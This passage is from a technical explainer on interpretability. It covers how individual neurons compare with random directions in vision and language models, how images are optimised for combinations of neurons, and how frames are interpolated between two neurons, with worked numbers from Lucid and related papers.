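A neuron that is k standard deviations above its average adds only kσ/16, so it has to be about 16 standard deviations above average to match the combined variation of the others. If activations followed a normal distribution, this would practically never happen, and a high score would give almost no information about any particular neuron.

In real networks, many neurons are at zero on most images after a ReLU and fire strongly on a few. A neuron that fires at a fixed strength on one image in 257, and is zero on the rest, is exactly 16 standard deviations above its average when it fires. The largest of 256 random weights is usually about 0.18, roughly three times the typical one. A neuron with this weight has to be only about 5.5 standard deviations above its average to have the same effect, and one that fires on 3 per cent of images reaches that level. The top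 images of a random direction may therefore share a theme because of one or two selective neurons that happened to get large weights.

Neurons also don't vary independently. Images of the same kind excite many of the same neurons, so their points cluster together in activation space, and some cluster will lie furthest along any given direction. MNIST has only ten digits, so it isn't surprising that a random direction picks out a row of 2s. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and if their average scores along a random direction follow a normal distribution, the top class will usually be more than three standard deviations above the middle one. Photographs from this class and similar ones can fill the whole row. Their resemblance fits Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion about the space as a whole, since it shows that the layer puts similar images close together, but it doesn't show that the network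 treats this direction as a unit.

Zhou and colleagues picked five concepts and, for each, compared the best detector among the neurons of conv5 with the best one among the rotated axes. For most of the concepts, the neuron had both the more consistent top patches and the higher IoU. For "head", the rotated axis had top patches that looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower. Someone who saw only the top patches would have taken it for a good head detector. A neuron's top images can be misleading in the same way, because they may not show everything that activates it.

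*Feature Visualization* describes its findings as broadly consistent with both earlier papers. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert write that, in their experience, random directions in GoogLeNet often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. They give no rates, and they chose the random directions in their figure because they were interpretable, so the figure shows that such directions exist but not how common they are.

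I think the count is the better evidence on whether neurons have an advantage over random directions, because it covers the whole dataset and applies the same rule to both. It is consistent with some random directions looking meaningful, and even with some being meaningful. But a coherent set of pictures for an arbitrary combination of neurons is weak evidence that the combination matters, since many random combinations could be expected to produce one.

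### Removing a neuron or a random direction

Researchers can also compare neurons with random directions by removing them from the network and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed channels from AlexNet one at a time. Removing a conv5 channel that responded to beds lowered accuracy over 365 kinds of places only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent on youth hostels and by 15 per cent on bedrooms. For more than half of the channels in conv5, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 per cent. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 per cent.

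To remove a random direction, they rotated the activations, set one of the new values to zero and rotated back. The comparison is fair in that the 256 random directions carry the same total activity as the 256 neurons, because by Pythagoras the squares of an image's scores along any full set of perpendicular axes add up to |**a**|². But this activity is spread differently over the images.

For each direction, Zhou and colleagues recorded the largest drop in accuracy on any single class. These drops were larger for neurons than for random directions, both in AlexNet and in ResNet18, a newer image classifier. Neurons also mattered more for accuracy over all classes, but the difference was so small that the researchers had to magnify the graph's scale to show it. So neurons in these networks stand out mainly because each one matters a lot to a few classes, whereas the effect of a random direction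 is spread over more classes.

This specialisation also depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues switched off a random half of conv5's channels at each training step (dropout), the largest drops became much smaller and the layer had far fewer interpretable channels. Apparently, a network that cannot rely on any one channel has to spread the information over many.

### What singles out the neuron axes

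Nothing in the training labels mentions neurons, so their advantage needs an explanation. In a network without nonlinear functions, there would be no reason to expect any. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the example of two layers that only multiply by tables of weights, W₁ and W₂. One can rotate the output of the first layer by any rotation O and build the reverse rotation into the second:

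W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x

The output is the same for every O, so nothing in training favors one version over another. An individual neuron could represent any feature.

A ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each axis separately. Take a neuron layer whose totals are (3, −4) before the ReLU. The ReLU turns them into (3, 0). Now rotate first, using the same axes as before:

0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−4) = −1.4

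−0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × (−4) = −4.8

Both values are negative, so the ReLU turns them into (0, 0), and rotating back gives (0, 0) instead of (3, 0). The rotation changes what the layer computes, which is what makes the neuron axes a privileged basis. (Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by rotating the activations after the nonlinear function and turning them back before the next layer.)

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether the activation function causes activations to line up with neurons. In ordinary networks, the function acts along the neuron axes, so the alignment could come from either the function or the neurons themselves. Bird designed functions that act along other directions instead, including one that acts along 48 directions in a layer of 24 neurons.

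Bird trained small networks to compress and rebuild images from MNIST and from CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. To see where the activation vectors lay, he swept a narrow cone around the activation space and measured the share of vectors inside it at each angle. In the example above, a vector counted as inside if it was within about 26 degrees of the cone's centre (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9). The share was low at every angle before training, but after training it rose each time the cone pointed along a special direction. When the special directions differed from the neuron axes, the vectors did not gather around the neuron axes.

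This is direct evidence that the activation function causes the alignment in these networks. Bird removed other possible causes, including normalisation, and put no activation function immediately before the layer under study, so the alignment was not simply the direct effect of an activation function on the vectors. But the networks were small, and their task was to reconstruct images. Vectors that cluster around an axis also need not share a meaning. Bird found neurons that matched single human categories by repeating the analysis on subsets of the data, but notes that alignment over the whole dataset only suggests such matches.

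Separately trained networks can also be used to test whether the axes are special. If a network's axes were arbitrary, two networks trained from different starting weights might arrange the images the same way but have no neurons in common. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) pairs up the neurons of two image networks and measures how well their responses agree, then gradually rotates one network's axes and measures again. The original axes agreed better than chance, including between networks with different architectures and between networks trained on different classes (CIFAR10 and CIFAR100). This test needs no list of concepts, so it avoids the main limitation of Broden. It shows that training tends to produce similar neurons, but it doesn't test whether people can interpret them.

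### Rotated axes in language models

The MLP neurons of a language model have a privileged basis, but the running state that passes from layer to layer, called the residual stream, is different. Each block reads from it by multiplying it by a table of weights, and adds its result back in. Barez and colleagues write this (leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation) as

h′ = h + Attn(h)

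h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the state before the layer and Attn is the attention block, which moves information between words. One can rotate the whole stream and absorb the reverse rotation into the tables of weights, as in the example of two linear layers. On this account, a single axis of the residual stream should be no more meaningful than a random direction.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this prediction on 12 language models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. They took the values of the residual stream for a set of sentences and compared each axis with a target, such as an axis of another model. For every target, they found the model's best-correlated axis on one part of the data and measured the correlation on another part. Then they rotated the stream by Q^α, as in *Network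 Dissection*, and repeated the procedure.

The original axes did slightly better than random ones. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation, and all 12 pairs showed a drop. Correlations were much lower in comparisons using brain scans of people reading the same sentences, and fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another.

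A third set of targets was properties of language that people can name, including whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a category is right ("caterpillars, and other insects" as against "caterpillars, and other gems"), and how pleasant a word's meaning is. Depending on the property, the original axes beat the random ones by 0.018 to 0.054 in correlation, and did so in 9 to 12 of the 12 models. This is the closest counterpart to Bau and colleagues' test, and the advantage is much smaller than in AlexNet. However, the two figures are not on the same scale, because a small change in correlation can move many axes across a cut-off like 0.04.

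The advantage of the original axes mostly develops during training. De Varda and colleagues studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. They compared pairs of models that differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end.

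It is unclear why the residual stream would have preferred axes. de Varda and colleagues suggest that one source is Adam, the method that adjusts the weights in training. Adam uses a separate step size for each weight, so it treats the axes individually even though the model's main operations don't. Another possibility is that some axes receive most of their input from a few MLP neurons and therefore respond to similar inputs as those neurons. The study tests neither explanation.

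The researchers then searched for the best rotation, using gradient ascent to raise the correlations on training data. The rotated axes beat the original ones in every model and for every target, usually by much more than the gap between original and random axes. A single rotation could serve all 16 language tasks at once, which is not very surprising, because a model has many hundreds of axes and a rotation can turn one of them towards each property on a short list. Still, the results show that some directions follow these properties much better than any single original axis of the stream.

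The authors also report that Khosla and colleagues (2026) found that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in networks for vision and hearing than in language models. This may be because a language model has to use the same state for grammar, meaning and reasoning at once. If this comparison holds, looking at neurons one at a time should work better in an image classifier than in the residual stream of a language model.

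A neuron may have several meanings even though a ReLU singles out its axis, as unit 55 of mixed4e does. Random rotation is unlikely to make such a neuron easier to interpret, because it mixes in hundreds of others. A rotation chosen to meet a goal can do better. ROTATE, for example, rotates a language model's neuron towards a few words at a time. Avrahamy and colleagues found that removing one of the resulting components could stop the neuron from responding to one kind of input, or from promoting one concept, while largely preserving its other roles.

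## How is one image optimised for several neurons at once?

Researchers can study a combination of neurons by ranking photographs by their score along it, as in the comparisons with random directions, or by generating an image that maximises the score. Gradient ascent works as it does for a single neuron, except that the score is a weighted sum of activations. An image can reach a high sum with only one of the neurons firing, so designing the score takes more care.

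### The procedure

For a convolutional network such as GoogLeNet, the steps are:

1. Choose a layer.
2. Choose a weight for each of its channels. One can draw the weights at random, set them by hand (for example, 1 for two channels and 0 for the rest), or copy them from the activations that a real image produces.
3. Write the weighted sum as an objective.
4. Optimise an image for this objective with the usual remedies against noise, ideally from several random starts.
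5. Rank real images by the same weighted sum, and compare the top ones with the optimised image.

If v₁, v₂ and so on are the weights, and A[x, y, z] is again the activation of channel z at position (x, y), the objective for the whole grid is

f(I) = (1 / HW) Σ (v₁A[x, y, 1] + v₂A[x, y, 2] + …), summed over all positions (x, y)

The part in brackets is the dot product **a** · **v**, where **a** is the layer's activation vector at that position. The objective for a single position is this dot product without the average. The Lucent library has built-in objectives for both cases, and the user supplies one weight per channel.

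Adding the objectives of two channels i and j in the same layer is a special case:

f_i(I) + f_j(I) = (1 / HW) Σ (A[x, y, i] + A[x, y, j]) = (1 / HW) Σ **a** · (**e**ᵢ + **e**ⱼ)

Optimising for the sum of two channels is therefore the same as optimising for the direction **e**ᵢ + **e**ⱼ. Dividing this vector by its length, √2, gives a vector of length 1 with the same best image, because multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change which image scores highest. Malov (2025), in *Neuron Activations to CLIP Embeddings*, uses this fact to search only pairs of weights on a circle for two neurons, instead of a whole grid.

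One can also add channels from different layers, since each activation has a gradient with respect to the image. An example in the Xplique library's manual, on a page with the same title as the 2017 article *Feature Visualization*, adds an output neuron with weight 1, a whole layer with weight 3 and a channel of another layer with weight −5. Such a sum is a joint objective, but it isn't a direction in any layer's activation space. GoogLeNet computes the later of two layers from the earlier one, and no part of it takes their joined activations as input, although one could call the weights a direction in that joined space. An image optimised for channels from two layers can show how they fire together, but not whether a direction within one layer is meaningful.

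With negative weights, it also matters whether the score uses the activations or the totals before the ReLU. After the ReLU, a channel with a negative weight stops affecting the score once it reaches zero. Before the ReLU, the score keeps rising as the total falls, so the image may fill up with whatever suppresses that channel most. However, the totals are more useful at the start of the optimisation, because a channel at zero after the ReLU usually has a gradient of zero, which gives no information about how to make it fire.

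### Two channels in one image

A published run of code from Lucid, the library that came with the 2017 article, uses unit 111 of mixed4b, labelled "large fluffy", and unit 476 of mixed4a, labelled "art", both before the ReLU. After 512 steps, an image optimised for the first channel alone scored 791, and one for the second alone scored 1,147. An image optimised for their sum scored 1,273.

The two separate scores add up to 1,938, and the joint image reached 66 per cent of that total. This is only slightly more than an image could reach with the second channel alone. A score of 1,147 on that channel and zero on the first would give 59 per cent, which is 126 points below the joint image's total score.

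The code prints only the total score, not each channel's contribution. If 791 and 1,147 are close to the highest scores the two channels can reach, the first contributes between 126 and 791 to the joint image's score, and the second between 482 and 1,147. The balance could be anywhere from the first channel at full strength and the second at 42 per cent, to the first at 16 per cent and the second at full strength. Recording the two scores separately would show the actual balance, and is worth doing for any joint image.

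The figure of 66 per cent also doesn't measure how far the two channels conflict in general. Each score comes from a single run with random noise and random shifts, and 512 steps is only a fifth of the number in the 2017 recipe, so longer runs might change all three scores. The units are also arbitrary. Doubling a channel's incoming weights and its constant, and halving the weights that the next layer applies to it, would leave the network's outputs unchanged but double the channel's scores and change the percentage. This sum is also not a direction, because the two channels belong to different layers.

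The same code also optimises an image for a random direction in mixed4d, with 528 weights drawn from a normal distribution. That image scored 61, which isn't comparable with the other scores because it comes from a different layer and the code doesn't scale the weights to length 1. Their length is about √528, or 23.

About half of these random weights are negative, so the objective rewards activation in roughly 264 of the 528 channels and penalises it in the rest. As with the top photographs for a random direction, a recognisable picture may come from only a few channels with large positive weights, or from a group of channels that tend to fire together.

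### Why one neuron can dominate the sum

A single neuron that fires very strongly can produce a high dot product, and this matters more when an image is optimised to maximise it. Along the direction (1, 1)/√2, which weights two neurons equally, activations of (4, 4) score 5.66, but (10, 0) scores 7.07. Gradient ascent therefore favours an image that does not activate the second neuron.

This is especially likely when one neuron can rise only at the other's expense. Suppose that the highest activations the neurons can reach alone are M₁ and M₂, and that together they can only reach points on the line

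a₁/M₁ + a₂/M₂ = 1

At one end of the line, the first neuron is at its maximum, M₁, and the second is at zero. At the other end, the second is at its maximum, M₂, and the first is at zero. The sum a₁ + a₂ changes steadily from M₁ to M₂ along the line, so its highest value is always at an end. If M₂ is larger, the best image for the sum is the one that excites only the second neuron. With Lucid's two scores as the maxima, the best sum would be 1,147 under this trade-off and 1,938 if the neurons didn't interfere. The actual sum of 1,273 is much closer to 1,147, though with single runs this is only a hint that the two channels compete.

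Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, optimised images for pairs of output neurons. When they only added an objective for the second neuron, one of the two often dominated the search. They got more interesting results by also encouraging the two neurons to have similar activations.

A more general remedy is to multiply the dot product by the cosine similarity between the activations and the direction. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, give the formula, in which a power p sets how much the angle counts:

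score = (**a** · **v**) × (cos θ)^p = (**a** · **v**)^(p+1) / (|**a**| |**v**|)^p

The activations (10, 0) are at 45 degrees to the direction (1, 1)/√2, so their cosine similarity is 0.707. Multiplying by it once reduces their score from 7.07 to 5.00. The activations (4, 4) lie exactly along the direction and keep their 5.66, so they now come out ahead. The table adds an intermediate case and higher powers:

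| Activations | Dot product | With p = 1 | With p = 2 | With p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 7.07 | 5.00 | 3.54 | 1.77 |
| (7, 2) | 6.36 | 5.56 | 4.86 | 3.72 |
| (4, 4) | 5.66 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 5.66 |

A higher power p means that a single neuron must fire more strongly to outweigh a balanced image. If only the first neuron fires, it needs an activation of 8 to match the score of (4, 4) with the plain dot product, 11.3 with p = 1, 16 with p = 2 and 32 with p = 4. Even a high power therefore doesn't rule out an image that activates mostly one neuron, if that neuron has a much larger range than the other.

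*Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models* (Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) keeps the dot product in its objective because cosine similarity ignores the length of the activation vector. Cosine similarity alone would give activations of (0.01, 0.01) the same score as (4, 4), so the resulting image might barely excite either neuron.

The power has no standard value. Xplique's objective for directions uses 2 by default. Hamblin and colleagues used 4, and *Simple Activation Atlas*, a code example that reproduces the method of Carter and colleagues with Lucid, also uses 4. If activations may be negative, an odd power can give the opposite of the intended direction the same score as the direction itself. For example, the vector (−4, −4) has a dot product of −5.66 and a cosine similarity of −1 with the intended direction, and with p = 1 the two minus signs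 cancel.

*Simple Activation Atlas* avoids this by replacing any value of the cosine term below 0.1 with 0.1. This probably also helps at the start of optimisation, when the image is random noise and its cosine similarity may be close to zero. The fourth power of such a small value is so tiny that the objective would hardly change from one step to the next. With a fixed minimum, the dot product can still guide the first steps.

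### Neurons with different ranges

Equal weights don't give neurons equal influence if one neuron's activations are typically ten times as large as another's. Hamblin and colleagues therefore first optimise an image for each neuron alone, then divide that neuron's activations by the highest value it reached. A value of 1 then means that a neuron is as active as it was when optimised alone. One could also divide each neuron's activations by how much they vary across real images. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) plots activations in standard deviations because their scale is arbitrary. The first method depends on how well the optimisation worked, and the second on the choice of images.

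Neither method accounts for neurons that tend to fire together. Carter and colleagues account for them with whitening, which they describe as a way to "unstretch" the activation space. They took their weights from real activations by collecting activation vectors from a million photographs and averaging similar ones, then made an image for each average. Some neurons are active on most photographs, so they have large weights in many of these averages and, without whitening, could appear in many of the images.

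In *Simple Activation Atlas*, whitening starts with a table C, whose entry for neurons i and j is the average of aᵢ × aⱼ over many images. It then replaces the direction **v** with

**v**′ = C⁻¹**v**

where C⁻¹ is the inverse of the table. This is equivalent to stretching and squeezing the activation space until every direction has the same average squared score, and taking the dot product there.

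A case with two neurons shows the effect on range. Suppose that the first neuron typically has a size of 10 and the second a size of 1, and that they vary independently around zero. The diagonal entries of C are then 100 and 1, and the others are 0. For the target (10, 1), whitening gives

**v**′ = (10/100, 1/1) = (0.1, 1)

Without whitening, an image that matches the target gets 10 × 10 = 100 points from the first neuron and 1 × 1 = 1 point from the second, whereas with whitening it gets 1 point from each.

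The second effect of whitening occurs when neurons fire together. Suppose that both neurons have an average squared activation of 1, and that the average product of their activations is 0.9. Whitening turns the direction (1, 0) into about (5.3, −4.7). The second neuron had no weight in the original direction, but it now has a negative weight almost as large as the first neuron's positive weight. The resulting image should therefore emphasise whatever excites the first neuron but not the second.

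Carter and colleagues found that whitening can improve the images, but wrote that they did not fully understand why. Whitening also changes what the image represents. In the last example, the new direction is about 42 degrees away from the old one, so someone who labels the image as a picture of the first neuron could be misled. A fair comparison with photographs requires ranking the photographs by the whitened weights too.

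### Adding neurons with known meanings

Instead of using random weights, one can choose neurons whose meanings seem clear and predict what their sum will show. In the best-known example, from the 2017 article *Feature Visualization*, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave an image of a black and white mosaic. The article compares this to arithmetic with word vectors. Word2Vec, a 2013 method, represents each word as a vector, and in the standard example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to the vector for "queen".

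Neuron arithmetic only partly resembles word arithmetic, which adds points that represent words and looks for the word nearest to the result. Neuron arithmetic instead adds weights in an objective and looks for the image with the highest score. That image may not combine both meanings, as the activations (10, 0) showed. The article also doesn't report how many pairs of neurons its researchers tried, so the mosaic shows that such sums can work but not how often they do.

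Goh and colleagues found something closer to word arithmetic in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. They made pictures of printed words, ran them through the part of CLIP that processes images, and subtracted the average activations for many words from each word's activations. With the resulting vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave "queen". Such sums worked in some cases, as long as they left out neurons that respond to spelling, such as one that detects the ending "-ing".

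Subtracting the average matters because all the pictures show black text on a white background. The pictures of "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 before the subtraction, mostly because of this shared appearance. The similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" was 0.52 after the average was subtracted, which the researchers still regarded as a sign of bias.

They also found combinations of neurons for emotions. English has more words for emotions than CLIP's image part has emotion neurons, so they asked which neurons it combines to recognise the others. If one ignores where things are in the image, CLIP's score for how well an image and a text match is approximately

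match = **x**_image · (W **x**_text) / (|**x**_image| |**x**_text|)

Here **x**_image contains the activations of the image neurons, **x**_text represents the text, and W is a table of weights. For a fixed text, such as "I am feeling jealous", W **x**_text is a list of weights over the image neurons, which defines a direction in the space of their activations.

The researchers calculated these directions for a list of emotion words, with three different sentences for each word. They then trained a classifier to tell the emotions apart using as few neurons as possible, and removed neurons that respond to pairs of letters by hand. The results included:

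jealous = success + grumpy

bored = relaxed + grumpy

surprised = celebration + shock

intimate = soft smile + heart − sick

To find these sums, the researchers started from the word and worked out which neurons contribute to it. The black and white mosaic was instead made by choosing the neurons first and then optimising an image for their sum. The word sums therefore describe how CLIP matches images with sentences, not what an image optimised for "success + grumpy" would look like.

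To check the sums, the researchers took the most important neuron in each, artificially raised its activation while the network processed a blank image, and confirmed that the match with the emotion word improved. This supports the first term of each sum but doesn't test the other terms, or whether the terms work better together. The neurons' names are the researchers' own summaries. Some sums follow associations in the training data instead of the word's meaning. For example, according to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the direction for "confident" includes a neuron that responds to overweight people.

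Choosing neurons by hand works only for concepts that can be built from a few recognisable neurons. OpenAI reported that CLIP can often recognise a photograph of San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. The concept also didn't seem to be a sum of units such as "California" and "city". They suspected that CLIP represents it as some other direction or in a more complicated form.

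### Blends, separate objects and new content

Whether a joint image shows a blend depends partly on how the objective treats position. Suppose the grid has only two positions. One image excites the first neuron on the left and the second on the right, with activations of (8, 0) on the left and (0, 8) on the right. Another excites both neurons equally, with activations of (4, 4) at each position. Along (1, 1)/√2, every position in both images scores 5.66, so the two images have the same average. The plain channel objective therefore doesn't favour a blend over two objects side by side.

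Multiplying by the cosine similarity at each position, with p = 1, lowers the first image's score to 4.00 and leaves the second's at 5.66. The cosine has to be calculated before averaging, because the average activations of both images are (4, 4), which would give a cosine of 1 for both. An objective for a single position also favours images in which the patterns are close together, since the same patch has to excite both neurons. But in the middle layers, this patch covers a large part of the image and may have room for two objects.

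The result also depends on what the neurons represent. "Black and white" describes colour and "mosaic" describes texture, so both can apply to the same spot. If the neurons represent two different objects, the image must either give each object its own space or contain a shape that activates both neurons. When Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues optimised images for pairs of output neurons, some images merged two objects into one coherent picture, and others showed a new facet of one of the neurons. They searched among images that a generative network could produce instead of optimising the pixels directly, so the coherence may come partly from that network.

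Some combinations may be impossible. Hamblin and colleagues give the example of a network that calculates "pointy" as x and "rounded" as −x, so no image can be both. Photographs alone cannot show whether two neurons are related in this way, because two things may never appear together in photographs even though the network could represent both at once. Hamblin and colleagues therefore tried to produce the combinations by optimising images.

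They chose pairs of neurons in GoogLeNet whose activations on ImageNet photographs had the highest, lowest or closest-to-zero correlation in their layer. For each pair, they optimised images for 60 directions spaced evenly around a circle, including directions in which one or both neurons had a negative weight. They repeated this with five random starts.

In an early layer, conv2d2, the two neurons with the lowest correlation respond to stripes in opposite orientations. Optimising an image to excite both neurons was very difficult, but the other combinations of signs were much easier. The two activations would pass through the next ReLU together only if both were positive, so Hamblin and colleagues suspect that the network has learned to prevent this combination. Another negatively correlated pair didn't show this pattern, so a negative correlation in photographs isn't enough to conclude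 that two neurons can't fire together.

Pairs with zero correlation also differed. In one pair, the neurons' activations traded off almost linearly, so when both were excited equally, each reached about half its maximum. In another, both could come close to their maximum in the same image. These are a few chosen examples, and the study doesn't estimate how common each kind of pair is. But they show that an image may fail to excite both neurons strongly either because they can't fire strongly together or because the objective favoured one of them. Hamblin and colleagues targeted each direction separately with the cosine term, which makes the second explanation less likely.

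Optimising an image for a sum of neurons can also isolate one of several concepts that a single neuron responds to. In the earlier example of superposition, the second neuron responds equally to cats and cars, but an image optimised for the sum of both neurons should show only a cat.

In a real network, one could try this on a neuron with mixed responses, such as the one for cats, foxes and car bodies, by adding a neuron that responds to only one of them. The 2017 article also suggests starting from a particular example and using optimisation to see how it would have to change for an additional neuron to fire. If something new appears, it could be a feature that the two neurons represent jointly, or a facet of one neuron that its own image did not show. Making several varied images for each neuron separately can help to tell which it is. Goh and colleagues found a surprising association without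 optimising an image, by combining the CLIP neurons that respond to Russia on a map. The combination responded strongly to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that has become a symbol of white nationalism in the United States. They concluded that the combination represents Russia as Americans see it.

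## How does one interpolate between two neurons, and what does the sequence show?

An image optimised for the sum of two neurons shows only one mixture of them. To see how the image changes with the mixture, one can optimise a series of images, shifting the weight in steps from one neuron to the other. *Feature Visualization* introduced this in 2017 and compared it to interpolation in generative models, where small steps through the model's internal space gradually turn one image into another. A generative model converts each intermediate point directly into an image, but here each image is optimised separately. The method also differs from interpolating activations, which changes the numbers inside a layer and runs the rest of the network on them.

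### One objective for each frame

Call each image in the series a frame, and let A(I) and B(I) be the channel objectives of the two neurons for an image I. With n frames, numbered from 0 to n − 1, the objective for frame i is

f_i(I) = (1 − w_i) A(I) + w_i B(I), where w_i = i / (n − 1)

The first frame has w = 0, so its objective depends only on A, and the last has w = 1, so its objective depends only on B. The optimiser updates all the frames together to increase the sum of their objectives. If the frames share no parameters, each affects only its own term, so this is equivalent to running a separate search for each frame.

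A published notebook for the Lucid library interpolates between units 476 and 460 of mixed4a, using their totals before the ReLU. Unit 476 is the "art" channel from the earlier joint image. The notebook first writes out the weights for five frames by hand. Because both units are in the same layer, each frame corresponds to a direction in that layer's activation space, at an angle of arctan(w / (1 − w)) from the axis of unit 476:

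| Frame | Weight on 476 | Weight on 460 | Angle from the axis of 476 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0° |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 18.4° |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 45° |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 71.6° |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 90° |

Equal steps in weight therefore turn the direction by unequal angles, 18.4 degrees in the first and last steps and 26.6 degrees in each middle step. Equal turns of 22.5 degrees would need weights of about 0, 0.29, 0.5, 0.71 and 1 on unit 460. But the angles depend on how each neuron's activations are scaled. Doubling the scale of one neuron's activations would change which mixture lies at 45 degrees, so equal angles are a sensible spacing only when the two neurons have comparable ranges.

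### Why the frames have different layouts

In the notebook's first series, round ovals start to appear in the art pattern in frame 1. Other differences between frames don't come from the weights. For example, eyes appear in different places from one frame to the next, and these layout changes can hide the smaller changes that the weights cause.

The channel objective averages over all positions, so many images with different layouts score about equally well, and the result depends on the random starting noise. In the notebook, five images optimised for unit 460 alone, with the same objective but different noise, all look different. A set like this is a useful control for any interpolation because it shows how much the frames would vary if the weights stayed the same.

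Each solution has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the search ends at that solution. One can line up the frames by enlarging the basins of solutions in which the frames' layouts match.

### Building the frames from a common part

Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, do this with a shared parameterisation. They build each frame from a part of its own and a part that all the frames have in common:

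P_i = σ(P_unique,i + P_shared)

P_i is the finished frame, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) maps every value to a valid brightness between 0 and 1. The shared part usually has a lower resolution than the unique parts. Changing it affects every frame, so its gradient is the sum of the frames' gradients. If an eye in the top left corner would improve most frames, the combined gradient pushes the shared part towards a suitable shape there, and each frame's unique part can then add detail.

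Mordvintsev and colleagues illustrate the effect with two variables, x and y, that each have to minimise

L(z) = (z² − 1)²

This loss is zero at z = 1 and z = −1. If x and y start at random and move independently, they are as likely to end with opposite signs as with the same sign. Now write x = s + u and y = s + v, where s is the shared part and u and v are the unique parts. The derivative of the loss is L′(z) = 4z(z² − 1), and a descent step of size η changes the variables by

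change in x = −η (2L′(x) + L′(y))

change in y = −η (L′(x) + 2L′(y))

The 2 arises because x moves with both s and u. Suppose x starts at 0.5 and y at −0.1, so L′(x) = −1.5 and L′(y) = 0.396. Without sharing, a step of 0.01 moves y from −0.1 to −0.104, towards −1. With sharing, the same step moves y to −0.093. Further small steps carry y past zero, and both variables end at 1.

Sharing doesn't guarantee that x and y will match. If x starts at 0.5 and y at −0.5, the derivatives are −1.5 and 1.5, so they still move apart. Sharing also leaves the objective unchanged, because x and y can still take any pair of values. Similarly, the unique parts still allow the frames to be any images, but more starting points now lead to matching layouts.

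In the Lucid notebook, the frames measure 128 by 128 pixels. Their shared part is a sum of smaller images, with 64, 32, 16 and 8 pixels per side, which the code smoothly enlarges to full size. At the two smallest sizes, the code also uses a separate image for each end of the series and gradually blends the two across the frames in between. This lets the broad layout drift over the series.

The notebook also includes some extreme cases with six frames. When the frames share everything, the six images are identical, although their objectives differ. With only a shared 8-by-8-pixel image, the total score is 363, and with a separate 8-by-8 image for each end, it is 449. A full series with the same two units reached 7,414 in another published run of Lucid. The coarse images alone therefore barely excite the two units, which depend mostly on finer detail. The notebook describes a yellow swirl in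 the top left corner that gradually turns into an eye when the shared and unique parts are combined. The layouts then match much better than before, though still not perfectly.

### Penalising differences between frames

Another method penalizes the objective for differences between frames. Lucent, the PyTorch version of Lucid, measures these differences as the distance between two frames' activations in a chosen layer, and reduces the penalty for frames that are further apart in the series. The Lucid notebook applies the penalty in layers mixed3b and mixed4a with a factor of 0.1.

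Unlike a shared parameterisation, this penalty changes the objective, because a frame's score now depends on its neighbours. Suppose one image scores 100 for a frame's own weights, and another scores 97 but looks more like the neighbouring frames. With penalties of 5 and 1, their scores become 95 and 96, so the second image now scores higher, even though it is worse for the two neurons. Applying the penalty in mixed4a is a particular problem because that layer contains units 476 and 460, so the penalty directly discourages the differences in their activation between frames that the series is supposed to show.

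The notebook describes its version as a mostly aesthetic experiment. According to Lucent's documentation, sharing works quite well alone and the penalty "may just be obsolete". But the published interpolations in *Feature Visualization* and *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* use sharing and a penalty together, so part of their smoothness may come from the penalty. Sharing can also make a series more gradual, particularly when the coarse layout is a blend between the two ends. Testing whether a transition is really gradual would require repeating the series without either method and comparing the activations, even if the layouts no longer match.

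### What the scores of the example show

Optimised alone for 512 steps, unit 476 reached 1,281 and unit 460 reached 1,673. In the five-frame series, the weights on each unit add up to 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0 = 2.5. If every frame could excite both units as strongly as the separate images did, the total would be

2.5 × (1,281 + 1,673) ≈ 7,384

The actual total after 512 steps was 5,701, or 77 per cent. This could suggest that the frames achieve a good deal of mixing, but a series with no mixing at all could score as much. Suppose that each frame excited only the unit that contributes more with that frame's weights, and that the other unit stayed at zero. The frames would score 1,281, 961, 836, 1,254 and 1,673, for a total of 6,005, or 81 per cent. The real series scored slightly less than that. (A unit's total before the ReLU can also be negative when the unit isn't excited, so a real series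 with no mixing might score below 6,005.)

The scores also vary from run to run. Unit 476 alone reached 1,281 and 1,235 in two runs of the notebook, and 1,147 in the other published run, which used an older version of Lucid. With 1,147 in place of 1,281, the ceiling for the five frames falls to 7,048, and 77 per cent becomes 81 per cent. When the notebook optimised the two separate images in a single run, their scores summed to 2,811 instead of 2,954, about 5 per cent lower, although the task was the same. This run confirms that the code adds the frames' scores instead of averaging them. The gap between the real series and one with no mixing is no larger than this variation between runs.

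The run with six identical frames is more informative about whether the two units can fire together. Its weights on each unit add up to 3, and its total was 6,464, so the one image must have had

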